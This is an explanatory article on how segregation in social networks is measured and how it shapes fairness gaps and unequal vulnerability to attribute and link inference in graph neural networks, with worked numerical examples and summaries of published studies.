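# Group segregation in networks and unequal fairness and privacy in graph neural networks

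## Networks, social groups and graph neural networks

People in a social network tend to have more ties within their own group than across groups. A network is segregated when ties across groups are rarer than they would be if people mixed at random. Graph neural networks are machine-learning models that represent each person partly through their connections, and they are used for credit scoring, predicting reoffending and recommending content or contacts, among other things. A segregated network may therefore give such a model information about gender, ethnicity or religion even when the data doesn't explicitly include it. Even if it does, this doesn't necessarily mean that some groups get worse predictions or weaker privacy.

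### A friendship network as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For example, a graph can represent friendships among six people, with a node for each person and an edge for each friendship. Ana, Ben and Cleo are Catholic, and Dan, Eva and Finn are Protestant. Each person is friends with the other two people of their own religion, and Cleo is also friends with Dan, so the graph has seven edges.

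A node's features are the facts the model receives about it. Here the only feature is the number of years in the current job: 2 for Ana, 4 for Ben, 6 for Cleo and 9 for Dan. The label is the outcome the model has to predict, such as whether the person would repay a loan. Religion is the sensitive attribute, the property that defines the groups being compared. Loveland and Koutra (2024) note in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* that features can contain a sensitive attribute explicitly or implicitly. Deleting a "religion" column removes the explicit information, but a parish school listed under education can still indicate a person's religion, and so can the edges.

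Six of the seven friendships join people of the same religion. The six people form fifteen possible pairs, only six of which share a religion, so seven friendships placed at random would include about three between people of the same religion. There are many ways to turn this comparison into an index. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) lists sixteen for ordinary graphs alone.

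### Why friends resemble one another

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. According to *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (Jackson, 2025), Lazarsfeld and Merton coined the word in 1954. Jackson also describes an early measurement of homophily, a 1977 study in which Verbrugge asked people to name their closest friend. In Detroit, the odds of naming a Catholic were 6.3 times as high for Catholics as for everyone else. In all 240 categories in the study, members had higher odds than non-members of naming someone from that category.

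Jackson attributes homophily to exposure and choice. Schools group children by age, house prices sort families by income, and people of one religion attend services together, so the people one meets are already similar. Even among people from different backgrounds, many seek out those who share their own. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, call the two sources induced homophily and choice homophily.

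How much each contributes depends on the attribute and the setting. The largest attempt to separate them is *Social capital II* by Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), which used the friendships of 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. People of below-median socio-economic status had 22.4% fewer high-status friends than high-status people's share of the population would imply. About half of the difference between low-status and high-status people in their shares of high-status friends came from exposure, meaning who else belonged to their schools, workplaces, neighbourhoods and religious groups. The other half came from friending bias, the study's term for a lower rate of befriending the high-status people who were present. Friending bias was 17% in neighbourhoods and slightly below zero in religious groups.

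Chetty and colleagues warn against reading friending bias as personal preference. A school that teaches its pupils in separate tracks will show friending bias at the school level even if no pupil cares about social class. Measuring by classroom instead would count the same separation as a difference in exposure.

In *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?*, Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 5,000 pupils in 228 Czech classrooms. They estimated the probability that a pupil would pick a same-group classmate if offered one from each group, where 0.5 means no preference. For gender, the estimate was 0.82 among girls and 0.83 among boys; for socio-economic status, it was 0.51 to 0.52. Same-gender preference grew as the other gender's share of the class rose, so it is not a fixed trait. The estimated preference may also reflect influences that the class list doesn't record,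 such as a seating plan that keeps boys and girls apart. By contrast, Altenburger and Ugander found only slight gender homophily in the Facebook networks of 97 American colleges.

Observational data may never cleanly separate exposure from preference. Jackson gives the example of a student who attends a university full of similar people. This could be a matter of exposure, or the student could have chosen the university because of those people. A model that receives only the finished network gets the same edges either way, so the distinction matters more to anyone who wants to change the network.

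### One layer of a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. In each layer, the network aggregates the current representations of a node's neighbours and uses the result to update the node's own representation, a step called message passing.

The simplest way to aggregate is to take an average. Cleo's three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Dan, have been in their jobs for 2, 4 and 9 years. The average is 5, so a layer that only took this average would output 5 for Cleo.

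The graph convolutional network, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, refines this in two respects. Each node counts as its own neighbour, so that it keeps some of its own information, and each contribution shrinks with the number of connections at both ends of the edge. For a single node *i* the rule is

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\; h_j W\right)$$

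where *h* is a node's current list of numbers, *N(i)* is the set of neighbours of *i*, and *d* is a node's number of neighbours. The matrix *W* holds weights that the model learns in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Cleo and Dan have three neighbours each, and Ana and Ben have two each. Ana's and Ben's numbers therefore get a weight of about 0.29, and Cleo's and Dan's own get 0.25. The weighted sum is 0.29 × 2 + 0.29 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 6, or about 5.5. "Averaging the neighbours" is therefore a fair simplification. The layer then multiplies the sum by *W* and applies σ.

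After one layer, Cleo's representation depends on Cleo's direct friends. A second layer repeats the operation on the updated numbers. Dan's updated number already depends on Eva's and Finn's, so after the second layer Cleo's does too. With *k* layers, information travels *k* steps. Other GNNs keep this scheme but change some of its components. The graph attention network, for example, computes the weight of each edge from the features of the two nodes it connects, instead of fixing it based on how many connections they have.

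Religion is not part of the calculation, so it can influence Cleo's representation only through the features or through who is whose neighbour.

### Predicting labels and predicting links

In node classification, the model outputs a probability for every possible label of each node and predicts the label with the highest probability. Usually only some nodes have known labels, and training adjusts the weights *W* until the model's outputs fit those labels. Kipf and Welling tested their network on Cora, a graph of 2,708 scientific papers joined by citations, with seven subject classes and only 20 labelled papers per class. Training also used the features of the unlabelled papers, because the network passes features along the edges.

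In link prediction, the model estimates whether two nodes are or will become linked. A common method, which Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021) use in *FairDrop*, multiplies the two nodes' representations entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If Ana's representation were (1, 2) and Dan's (2, 0.5), the total would be 3 and the score about 0.95, so the model would confidently predict that they are or will become friends. Such scores are often used to rank lists, such as suggestions of people to follow. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, therefore treat the task as ranking candidate pairs, where pairs near the top get far more attention than those further down.

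A node classifier learns from labels recorded separately from the network, such as loan repayments, while a link predictor learns from the network's own edges. Any segregation in those edges is therefore part of both the link predictor's input and its target.

### Measuring unequal predictions

Two measures of unequal treatment recur throughout the research on GNNs. Write *s* for the sensitive attribute, with values 0 and 1, *Y* for the true label and *Ŷ* for the prediction, where 1 is the favourable outcome. The statistical parity gap, which many papers call the demographic parity gap, is the difference between groups in how often they receive the favourable prediction:

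$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s=1)\right|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people who truly belong in the favourable class. *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* (2025) defines both in this way for node classification, and describes the idea behind equal opportunity as independence from the sensitive attribute once the true label is given:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s=0, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s=1, Y=1)\right|$$

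The two can come apart completely. Suppose a bank has 100 Catholic and 100 Protestant applicants, of whom 60 and 30 would repay, and a model approves exactly those 90. The parity gap is 0.30 and the equal opportunity gap is zero. Now suppose that 50 in each group would repay and the model approves 40 in each. The parity gap is zero. But if all 40 approved Catholics are good payers and only 20 of the approved Protestants are, then the model has recognised 80% of the good payers in one group and 40% in the other, a gap of 0.40. Which measure matters depends on whether the labels themselves deserve trust, and neither formula can settle that. (The abbreviation "EO" needs care. Spinelli and colleagues use it for equalized odds, which also counts differences in false positives.)

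Link prediction deals with pairs of people, so each prediction involves two sensitive attributes, one for each person. Pairs are usually sorted into same-group and cross-group. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) defines the parity gap as the difference between the average predicted probability of a link in same-group pairs and in cross-group pairs. It uses the probabilities directly because a ranking has no natural cut-off between "link" and "no link". The equal opportunity gap considers only pairs who are actually connected, and compares how often the model recognises the connection in same-group and in cross-group pairs.

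*k-hop Fairness* (2026) calls this two-way sorting the standard approach, and several recent papers object to it. With two groups there are three types of pair: Catholic with Catholic, Protestant with Protestant, and mixed. Their average scores might be 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. If the two same-group types were equally numerous, the same-group average would be 0.6, the same as the mixed average. The parity gap would then be zero, even though links between Protestants score half as high as links between Catholics. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) made this criticism in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, and Oldenburg and colleagues reproduced it.

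### Inferring what was meant to stay private

Attribute inference means deducing a person's hidden attribute from the graph or from a model's outputs. It doesn't require a neural network. For example, if Ana hides her religion but her friends Ben and Cleo both display theirs as Catholic, a majority vote among them predicts that she is Catholic too. Altenburger and Ugander study this kind of guess with gender as the hidden attribute. An attacker can also train a second model to predict the attribute from the representations inside a GNN.

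Link inference means deducing from a model's outputs whether two nodes were connected in its training graph. In *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2023) examine such an attack on node classifiers. It exploits a side effect of message passing, which tends to give connected people more similar output probabilities than unconnected people. The attacker already knows some of the edges, perhaps from public friend lists, and trains a classifier on those pairs to tell connected from unconnected by how similar the model's outputs are for the two people. The attacker then applies the classifier to pairs whose status is secret. Inferring links can also help an attacker infer attributes, since information about a person's friends may reveal what that person has chosen not to disclose.

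Membership inference means deducing whether a node was in the training data. This is trivial in the setting of Zhong and colleagues, because every node in the graph is present during training. It is no longer trivial when the model also makes predictions for people who were absent from the training data.

Plain accuracy is a poor way to score these attacks. One of the graphs in the study by Zhong and colleagues, a sample of the Slovak social network Pokec, has 4,037 users and 8,203 friendships, so only about one pair in a thousand is connected. An attack that always predicted "not friends" would be right 99.9% of the time and reveal nothing. Balanced attack accuracy avoids this by giving connected and unconnected pairs equal weight. An attack that correctly identifies 70% of friendships and 90% of unconnected pairs scores 0.80, while one that always predicts "not friends" scores 0.5, the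 same as tossing a coin. A privacy disparity is a difference between groups in how well the same attack succeeds, for instance 0.75 on friendships among Catholics and 0.60 on friendships among Protestants.

### From segregated networks to unequal outcomes

These definitions allow an exact statement of the argument that connects friendship patterns to unfair models. It consists of five claims:

1. Social networks are segregated along lines such as gender, ethnicity, religion or class.
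2. Segregation reveals groups, so that a person's connections disclose the sensitive attribute even when the features omit it.
3. Message passing strengthens this signal.
4. Predictions about people, and recommendations of new connections, become unequal as a result.
5. Privacy risks become unequal as well.

Kariotakis and Konar state the first four claims in a few lines to motivate their method, and many papers on fair GNNs open similarly. But one claim can be false while the others are true. For example, a network can be segregated by religion even though religion has no bearing on who repays a loan. The third claim might then hold, and the fourth might not.

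The fifth claim also depends on a different sense of "easy to distinguish". How easily Catholics can be told from Protestants by their connections depends on how much the density of connections within groups differs from the density across them. Link inference requires telling which pairs of people within a group are friends, which Zhong and colleagues found easier in sparsely connected groups.

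## How segregation in a network is measured

Many papers use "segregation" and "homophily" as synonyms. Bojanowski (2025) distinguishes them in *netseg*, a software package that computes indices of both, treating segregation as a property of a whole network and homophily as a tendency of individuals. Homophily generally leads to segregation, but segregation can also arise without it, for example through exposure alone. The indices in this section are computed from the finished network, so they all measure segregation, even those with "homophily" in their names. Two indices can still give different levels of segregation for the same network, and can even differ on which of two groups is more segregated.

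### A network of 100 people

An example network has 80 majority members, 20 minority members and 434 edges. Of the edges, 316 connect majority members to each other, 38 connect minority members to each other and 80 connect the two groups.

Group density is the number of edges present between two groups, or inside one, divided by the number possible there:

$$d_{gg} = \frac{m_{gg}}{n_g(n_g-1)/2}, \qquad d_{gh} = \frac{m_{gh}}{n_g\, n_h}$$

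where *m* counts edges and *n* counts members. The majority members form 3,160 pairs, so their density is 316/3,160, or 0.10. The minority members form 190 pairs and have a density of 0.20. Across the groups there are 1,600 pairs and the density is 0.05. Two minority members are therefore twice as likely to be friends as two majority members, and four times as likely as a mixed pair.

Even so, 51% of the minority's ties go outside the group, because the group is small. Each minority member is friends with 20% of the 19 others in the group, or 3.8 people on average, and with 5% of the 80 people outside it, or 4.0. An average majority member has 7.9 friends in their own group and 1.0 outside it.

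"Easy to distinguish" has two senses. Telling groups apart concerns the contrast between the link density within groups (0.10 or 0.20) and the density between them (0.05), while telling friends from non-friends concerns the density within each group. The majority has the lower within-group density here, so a minority is not necessarily the sparse group.

### The share of same-group edges

The index that papers on fair GNNs report most readily is the share of edges that join two people of the same group. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, define it as the sensitive homophily coefficient:

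$$\epsilon_{\text{sens}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \mathbb{1}(s_i = s_j)$$

where |*E*| is the number of edges and the indicator equals 1 if both ends have the same sensitive attribute and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 354/434, or 82%. Label homophily uses the same formula with the label in place of the sensitive attribute. The two can differ widely, for instance when friends usually share a religion but repay loans independently of one another.

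The E-I index contains the same information on another scale. It subtracts the number of internal, same-group edges *I* from the number of external ones *E*, and divides by the total:

$$\text{E-I} = \frac{E - I}{E + I} = 1 - 2\,\epsilon_{\text{sens}}$$

The E-I index runs from −1, when every edge stays within a group, to 1, when every edge connects different groups. The example network has 80 edges between groups and 354 within them, so its index is (80 − 354)/434, or −0.63.

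Neither index accounts for group sizes. In the example, 3,350 of the 4,950 possible pairs join people of the same group, so edges placed at random would already give a sensitive homophily of 68% and an E-I index of −0.35. A homophily of 68% therefore indicates no segregation with groups of 80 and 20, but it would indicate clear segregation with two groups of 50, where random placement would give about 49%. Saxena and colleagues therefore warn that an E-I index of zero does not mean random mixing.

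### Comparing with chance

Coleman's index corrects for group sizes, one group at a time. As netseg's *Coleman’s Homophily Index* sets it out (this netseg is a Python package with the same name as Bojanowski's), the formula for a group *g* with at least as many internal ties as expected is

$$S_g = \frac{m_{gg} - m^*_{gg}}{\sum_{i\in g} d_i - m^*_{gg}}, \qquad m^*_{gg} = \sum_{i\in g} d_i \cdot \frac{n_g - 1}{N-1}$$

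where *d* is a person's number of ties and *N* the size of the network. Coleman devised it for directed networks, so in a friendship network one counts each edge from both ends. The minority then has 156 ties, 76 of which lead to other minority members. Chance would give 156 × 19/99, or about 30. The index is (76 − 30)/(156 − 30), or 0.37. For the majority it is 0.44. For a group with fewer internal ties than expected, the denominator changes to *m\** so that the scale ends at −1.

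Assortativity puts the whole network into one number. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed measures of this kind, and Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, give the usual formula. For an undirected network it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i e_{ii} - \sum_i a_i^2}{1 - \sum_i a_i^2}$$

where *e* with the subscript *ii* is the fraction of edges inside group *i*, and *a* is the fraction of all edge ends that belong to the group. The majority has 712 of the 868 edge ends and the minority 156. If edge ends paired up at random, a fraction 0.82² + 0.18², about 0.705, of the edges would join people of the same group. The actual fraction is 0.816, so *r* = (0.816 − 0.705)/(1 − 0.705), which is about 0.37. Chance here depends on how many ties each group has, whereas in Coleman's index it depends on how many people each group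 has.

The within-group odds ratio, described in netseg's *Odds Ratio for Within Group Ties*, compares pairs of people instead of ties:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{connected same-group pairs}\;/\;\text{unconnected same-group pairs}}{\text{connected mixed pairs}\;/\;\text{unconnected mixed pairs}}$$

In the example this is (354/2,996)/(80/1,520), or 2.24. (The sample outputs in that documentation appear to be natural logarithms of the ratio, so a reader should check which of the two a program reports.)

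| Index | Example | Random mixing | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group density | 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.09 throughout | How likely is a given kind of pair to be connected? |
| Sensitive homophily | 82% | 68% | What share of edges stay within a group? |
| E-I index | −0.63 | −0.35 | How far do cross-group edges outnumber same-group ones? |
| Coleman's index | 0.44 majority, 0.37 minority | 0 | How far does one group keep to itself beyond what its size implies? |
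| Assortativity | 0.37 | about 0 | How far is the whole network from random mixing, given each group's number of ties? |
| Odds ratio | 2.24 | 1 | How much higher are the odds of a tie in a same-group pair than in a mixed one? |

The indices disagree about which group is more segregated. The odds ratio, calculated separately for each group, is higher for the minority (4.75) than for the majority (2.11), while Coleman's index is higher for the majority. A majority member's friends are 89% majority, compared with 80% expected by chance, which covers nine of the twenty percentage points between chance and complete separation. The minority's share of same-group friends rises by more, from 19% expected by chance to 49%, but this covers a smaller fraction of the distance to complete separation. Both rankings are correct because the indices define "more segregated" differently.

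### Small minorities and hidden asymmetries

*Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) sets out a requirement called constant baseline, which means that an index should have the same expected value in randomly wired networks regardless of how the nodes are grouped. The raw share of same-group edges fails this requirement. Assortativity meets it, at least approximately, but its behaviour away from zero is more contentious.

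Karimi and Oliveira simulated networks in which people had a fixed tendency of 0.8 to connect within their group. Assortativity was 0.6 when the groups were equal in size, but it fell towards zero as the minority shrank. On the coding platform GitHub, where women made up 6% of the network, it was 0.04. Dividing each entry of the mixing matrix by the two groups' population shares before computing assortativity raised it to about 0.15. The same adjustment raises the value for the 80/20 example from 0.37 to about 0.46. Among computer scientists who write papers together, unadjusted assortativity by gender rose from 0.06 in 1980 to 0.10 in 2010. The adjusted value hardly changed, so Karimi and Oliveira attribute the apparent rise to women's growing share of the field, which went from 11% to 21%.

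Newman's review *The structure and function of complex networks* counts the same property as an advantage. Because the coefficient weights people equally, rather than communities, small communities make "an appropriately small contribution". This suits a measure of how far the network's ties as a whole are from random, which a tiny minority hardly affects. But that minority may still be very closed, and a separate value for each group is more informative about this than any adjusted average.

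An average can also be zero when neither group mixes at random. Suppose that in the same population the density were 0.05 within the majority, 0.20 within the minority and 0.10 across groups. Assortativity would be −0.01, while Coleman's index would be 0.16 for the minority and −0.17 for the majority. Karimi and Oliveira regard such zeros as misleading, since the minority favours itself while the majority favours the minority. One can also defend the zero, because minority members have about 12 ties each and majority members about 6, and people connect roughly in proportion to those numbers. Whether this counts as segregation depends on whether one takes the difference in popularity as given.

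Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, proposed "unbiased homophily", an index for comparing datasets with different numbers and sizes of classes. Earlier work had listed desirable properties for such an index but found none that had them all. Unbiased homophily has all of them for undirected networks. For directed networks, such as networks of who follows whom, they proved that some of the properties contradict each other, so no index can have them all.

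Index names are also used inconsistently. *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (Rizi, Michielan and colleagues, 2025) uses "Coleman index" for a network-wide formula that resembles assortativity but calculates the level expected by chance from population shares. This formula gives 0.42 for the example. An index value is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

### Individuals and circles of friends

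All of these values are global, meaning that they describe a network or an entire group. A local value describes one person's neighbours. In the six-person network of Catholics and Protestants, two of Cleo's three friends are Catholic, so Cleo's local value for the sensitive attribute is 67%, while Ana's is 100%. The average local value of the six people is 89%, whereas 86% of edges join people of the same group, because people with many friends have more weight when edges are counted. In the network of 100, the global value of 82% describes the minority poorly, since on average only about 49% of a minority member's friends are from the same group. Message passing uses each node's own neighbours, so such differences can affect predictions in ways that a global value doesn't reveal.

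Rizi and colleagues measured homophily between the two levels, in cliques, which are sets of people who are all connected to one another. In six real networks, they measured homophily by sex separately for each clique size. On Pokec, the global index was −0.2, meaning that ties between men and women were somewhat more common than expected by chance. The index was −0.6 for pairs that belonged to no larger clique, but cliques closer to ten people showed homophily. They attribute this contrast to people using Pokec for both dating and socialising. In the Facebook networks of American colleges, homophily by sex also increased with clique size, although Altenburger and Ugander had found little of it overall. A global value near zero can therefore result from averaging opposite patterns within one network.

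### Social and geographical segregation

In September 2026, Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues (2026), in *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly*, shape connections, showed that several of the classical indices are special cases of one formula. It divides the distance between the observed network and random mixing by the distance between complete separation and random mixing:

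$$S_f = \frac{D_f(\sigma^{\text{observed}} \,\|\, \sigma^{\text{random}})}{D_f(\sigma^{\text{separate}} \,\|\, \sigma^{\text{random}})}$$

Here σ is the distribution of edges over the possible combinations of groups and places, and *D* measures how much two distributions differ. Both reference networks keep each group's number of ties.

One choice of *D* is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. In the 80/20 example, 70.5% of edges would stay within a group under random mixing, 81.6% actually do, and 100% would under complete separation. The distance from random mixing is therefore 0.111 for the actual network and 0.295 for complete separation, and the ratio of the two is 0.37, which equals the assortativity. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard choice, the same network scores only 0.12, even though both scales run from 0 to 1. If people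 connect only within predefined regions, the two versions become the dissimilarity index and the Theil index, which researchers have long used to measure residential segregation.

The framework also separates social from geographical segregation, which ordinary assortativity combines. Two towns where the groups live in different districts can have identical numbers of ties within and between groups, and hence the same assortativity, for different reasons. In one, people befriend their neighbours regardless of group. In the other, distance matters less but people prefer their own group. A new housing policy would probably reduce segregation more in the first town. Happenhofer and colleagues isolate social segregation by calculating what the network would look like if every region had the same mix of groups while preferences stayed the same. They isolate geographical segregation by keeping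 the effect of distance and removing the effect of group membership.

Applied to Facebook friendships in the United States, the method found more social than geographical segregation, with notable separation between Black and White people and between people with and without college degrees. The data count friendships between postal areas rather than between groups, so the estimates of group preferences depend on a statistical model. An earlier study, *Socio-economic Segregation in a Population-Scale Social Network* (Kazmina, Heemskerk and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar result using actual records of ties. It linked all 17.2 million registered residents of the Netherlands through family, household, work, school and neighbour ties. Assortativity by income was about twice as high in this network as in a comparison based on neighbourhoods. Happenhofer and colleagues object that where people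 live also shapes their social network, so such a comparison doesn't fully separate social from geographical segregation. The Dutch ties also record only shared settings, so two classmates count as connected even if they never speak.

### Structural bias as a wider notion

Segregation concerns who connects with whom. Groups can also differ in how many connections they have, how close they are to the centre of the network, or how easily information reaches them. Structural bias covers any systematic difference of this sort.

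Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *EDITS*, use the term in a more specific sense. They compare the groups' features after these have spread along the edges, as in a GNN. Their measure of attribute bias first takes each of the *M* features separately and computes the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' distributions, which is the average distance one would have to move the values of one group to match those of the other. It then averages over the features. For structural bias, they do the same with the propagated features *R*:

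$$b_{\text{stru}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} W\!\left(R_m^0, R_m^1\right), \qquad R = \left(\beta_1 P + \beta_2 P^2 + \dots + \beta_H P^H\right) X$$

*X* contains the normalised features. *P* mixes each node's value with those of its neighbours, and higher powers of *P* bring in values from nodes two, three or more steps away. The weights β usually decrease with distance, so close neighbours count more.

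Ana, Ben and Cleo, who are Catholic, have been in their jobs for 2, 4 and 6 years. If Eva, Finn and Dan, who are Protestant, have been in theirs for 5, 7 and 9, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' years is 3. If everyone's value is then replaced by the average of their own and their friends' values, the Catholics have 4, 4 and 5.25 and the Protestants have 6.75, 7 and 7. The distance falls to 2.5. But the groups overlapped before averaging, because Cleo had more years than Eva, and afterwards a cut-off at 6 separates them. A smaller Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't guarantee that groups are harder to tell apart.

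Dong and colleagues motivated the measure with two artificial networks, each with 500 men and 500 women. In the first, the features differed by gender but the edges were random, and propagation reduced the difference. In the second, both genders had the same feature distribution, but the edges formed separate communities of high-scoring men and low-scoring women, and propagation created a difference. Segregation alone would not have created it. If men and women formed two separate communities with the same mix of features and similar numbers of ties, averaging would leave the groups nearly alike, and the measure would be close to zero despite an assortativity of 1. Because the measure reflects the combined effect of edges and features, it cannot replace a segregation index.

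*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* collects a broader set of measures. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) distinguish properties of individual nodes from properties of whole groups. The node-level measures include:

- centrality, such as the number of neighbours, closeness to everyone else, or how many shortest paths run through a person;
- neighbourhood diversity, which is highest when half of a person's neighbours belong to each group;
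- effective resistance, which treats edges as electrical wires and is low between people with many short routes between them.

The group-level measures are assortativity, the average distance between members of different groups, the difference in how strongly ties concentrate on a few hubs, and "information unfairness", which compares how easily information flows within and between groups.

For any node-level measure *M*, the disparity is the difference between the group averages divided by the overall average:

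$$\omega_M = \frac{E[M \mid s=0] - E[M \mid s=1]}{E[M]}$$

A group can look disadvantaged on one measure of segregation and advantaged on another. In the 80/20 network, majority members average 8.9 ties and minority members 7.8, so with the majority as group 0, the disparity in degree is 0.13 in the majority's favour. Neighbourhood diversity favours the minority. If everyone had their group's average mix of friends, the diversity score would be 0.22 for the majority and 0.97 for the minority, whereas under random mixing both would be near 0.4. The minority scores high partly because its members prefer each other, which raised the share of their ties that stay within the group from 19% to 49%, almost an even split.

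A network's score on one measure also doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Marey and colleagues, who use the taxonomy to explain unequal link recommendations, found that assortativity in their artificial networks correlated positively with one of the resistance measures in some settings and negatively in others.

### Values for common fairness datasets

Researchers test fair GNNs on a few datasets, which differ in what their groups and edges represent. The homophily values below come from Jiang and colleagues, and the bias values, in thousandths, come from Dong and colleagues, who removed Pokec users with incomplete profiles. A dash means neither study gives the value.

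| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Edges | Sensitive homophily | Label homophily | Attribute bias | Structural bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | region | friendships | 95.3% | 73.2% | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Pokec-z | region | friendships | 95.1% | 71.2% | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| NBA | US or overseas | Twitter links | 72.4% | 39.2% | – | – |
| UCSD34 | gender | Facebook friendships | – | – | 0.53 | 0.68 |
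| German Credit | gender | similar accounts | – | – | 6.33 | 10.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | age | similar spending and payments | – | – | 2.46 | 4.45 |
| Recidivism | race | similar records and demographics | – | – | 0.95 | 1.10 |

In the two Pokec samples, the label is the user's field of work. In NBA, a dataset of basketball players, it is whether the player's salary is above the median. In all three datasets, people share a sensitive attribute with their contacts more often than they share a label. About half of the players should earn more than the median, so chance would give NBA a label homophily of about 50%. At face value, its label homophily of 39.2% means that players connect with players on the other side of the median more often than chance would predict.

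Jiang and colleagues' table of dataset statistics doesn't include the sizes of the sensitive groups, so one cannot convert its percentages into assortativity. But one can calculate how large a group would have to be for chance alone to produce them. If one of two groups has a share *p* of the people, random mixing gives a sensitive homophily of about *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 50% when the groups are equal in size. To match the observed values, one region would need about 98% of the users in Pokec-n and 97% in Pokec-z, and one nationality group about 83% of the players in NBA. The Pokec values therefore indicate strong segregation unless one region has nearly all the users. The NBA value is harder to judge, since a majority of 83% is more plausible.

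Dong and colleagues found that structural bias exceeds attribute bias in all six datasets. This alone doesn't prove that the edges make the groups more different, because the size of the structural measure depends on the chosen weights β. In German Credit, Credit Defaulter and Recidivism, researchers created the edges by linking people with similar records rather than recording social ties. Any segregation in Recidivism could partly result from using demographic information to create the edges.

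Even for Pokec, the 95% figure applies only to region. The samples were drawn by province, and people tend to befriend those who live nearby, so much of this segregation may be geographical. Rizi and colleagues found that men and women on Pokec mix slightly more than they would by chance. There is a similar contrast in the networks that Marey and colleagues used as models for their artificial ones, where assortativity is 0.81 for political affiliation among American blogs, but 0.06 for gender in a Facebook network and 0.10 for gender among French co-authors.

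## When connections reveal a person's group

Computing a segregation index requires knowing everyone's group. An attacker can see who is friends with whom, but some or all of the groups are hidden. How much the attacker can infer about them depends on how strongly friendships are tied to group, but also on how many friends people have and how many people disclose their group.

### When nobody discloses a group

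The stochastic block model is a random graph in which the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. It is useful for studying when edges alone identify groups, because whoever generates the graph knows the true groups and can compare them with the inferred ones. *Community detection and stochastic block models* (Abbe, 2017) surveys the results.

In the simplest version, *n* people form two groups of equal size. Two people are friends with probability *a*/*n* if they are in the same group and *b*/*n* if they are in different groups. Dividing by *n* means that, even as the network grows, a person has about *a*/2 friends in their own group and *b*/2 in the other. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, that is about five friends in their own group and one in the other.

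The groups are mirror images of each other, so no method can tell from the edges which of them is Catholic. A method can only sort people into two unnamed camps, and random sorting already gets about half of them right. In a large network, doing reliably better is possible only when

$$(a-b)^2 > 2(a+b)$$

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, the left side is 64 and the right side is 24, so the network meets the condition. With *a* = 7 and *b* = 5, the left side is 4 and the right side is still 24, so it doesn't. People have six friends on average in both networks, and even in the second, 58% of ties stay within a group. More computing power wouldn't help there, because the edges don't contain the information. Physicists conjectured this threshold in 2011, and a series of papers then proved it in both directions for two groups, as Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Stochastic block models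 with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*.

Chin and colleagues write the condition as *dλ*² > 1, where *d* is the average number of friends and *λ* is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). For two equal groups, *λ* equals the assortativity. If people have six friends each, assortativity must exceed 0.41 before the groups become detectable. With 100 friends each, it need only exceed 0.10, so segregation too mild to reveal people's groups in a sparse network can reveal them in a dense one.

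A rough argument explains the condition. If each person has *d* friends, there are about *dᵏ* people *k* steps away. Each step multiplies the correlation between their groups and the person's own by *λ*, so at distance *k* it is *λᵏ*. The total signal from everyone at that distance is (*dλ*)*ᵏ*, while random fluctuations grow as the square root of the number of people, or (√*d*)*ᵏ*. If *dλ*² is below 1, the fluctuations increasingly exceed the signal as the distance grows, and the evidence from different parts of the network never combines into one consistent split.

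Because *λ* is squared, its sign makes no difference, so connections reveal groups equally well whether people prefer their own group or avoid it. A network with *a* = 2 and *b* = 10, where people have one friend in their own group and five in the other, reveals the groups as well as one with *a* = 10 and *b* = 2. In a dating network of mostly heterosexual men and women, most connections would also be between groups. The groups are hidden in this model when *a* and *b* are close together.

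Sorting everyone correctly takes more. If the average number of friends stays fixed while the network grows, some people have no friends at all, and nothing in the edges could place them. The number of friends has to grow with the logarithm of *n*. When the edge probabilities are *a* log *n*/*n* and *b* log *n*/*n*, exact recovery is possible if

$$\left|\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b}\right| > \sqrt{2}$$

The values 10 and 2 pass again, with a difference of 1.75 against the required 1.41. The values 7 and 5 fail, with a difference of only 0.41. In a network of 1,000 people, the same values of *a* and *b* now give each person about 41 friends instead of six.

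### Small minorities and a real network

Unequal group sizes make it harder to define "better than guessing". In a population split 80/20, calling everyone a majority member is right 80% of the time but reveals nothing. Abbe contrasts this with a method that finds a set containing two-thirds of the majority and one-third of the minority. Guessing that people in the set belong to the majority and everyone else to the minority is right only 67% of the time, yet being in the set is evidence about a person's group. Abbe's general definition of detection therefore requires only that members of the two groups have different chances of being in the set.

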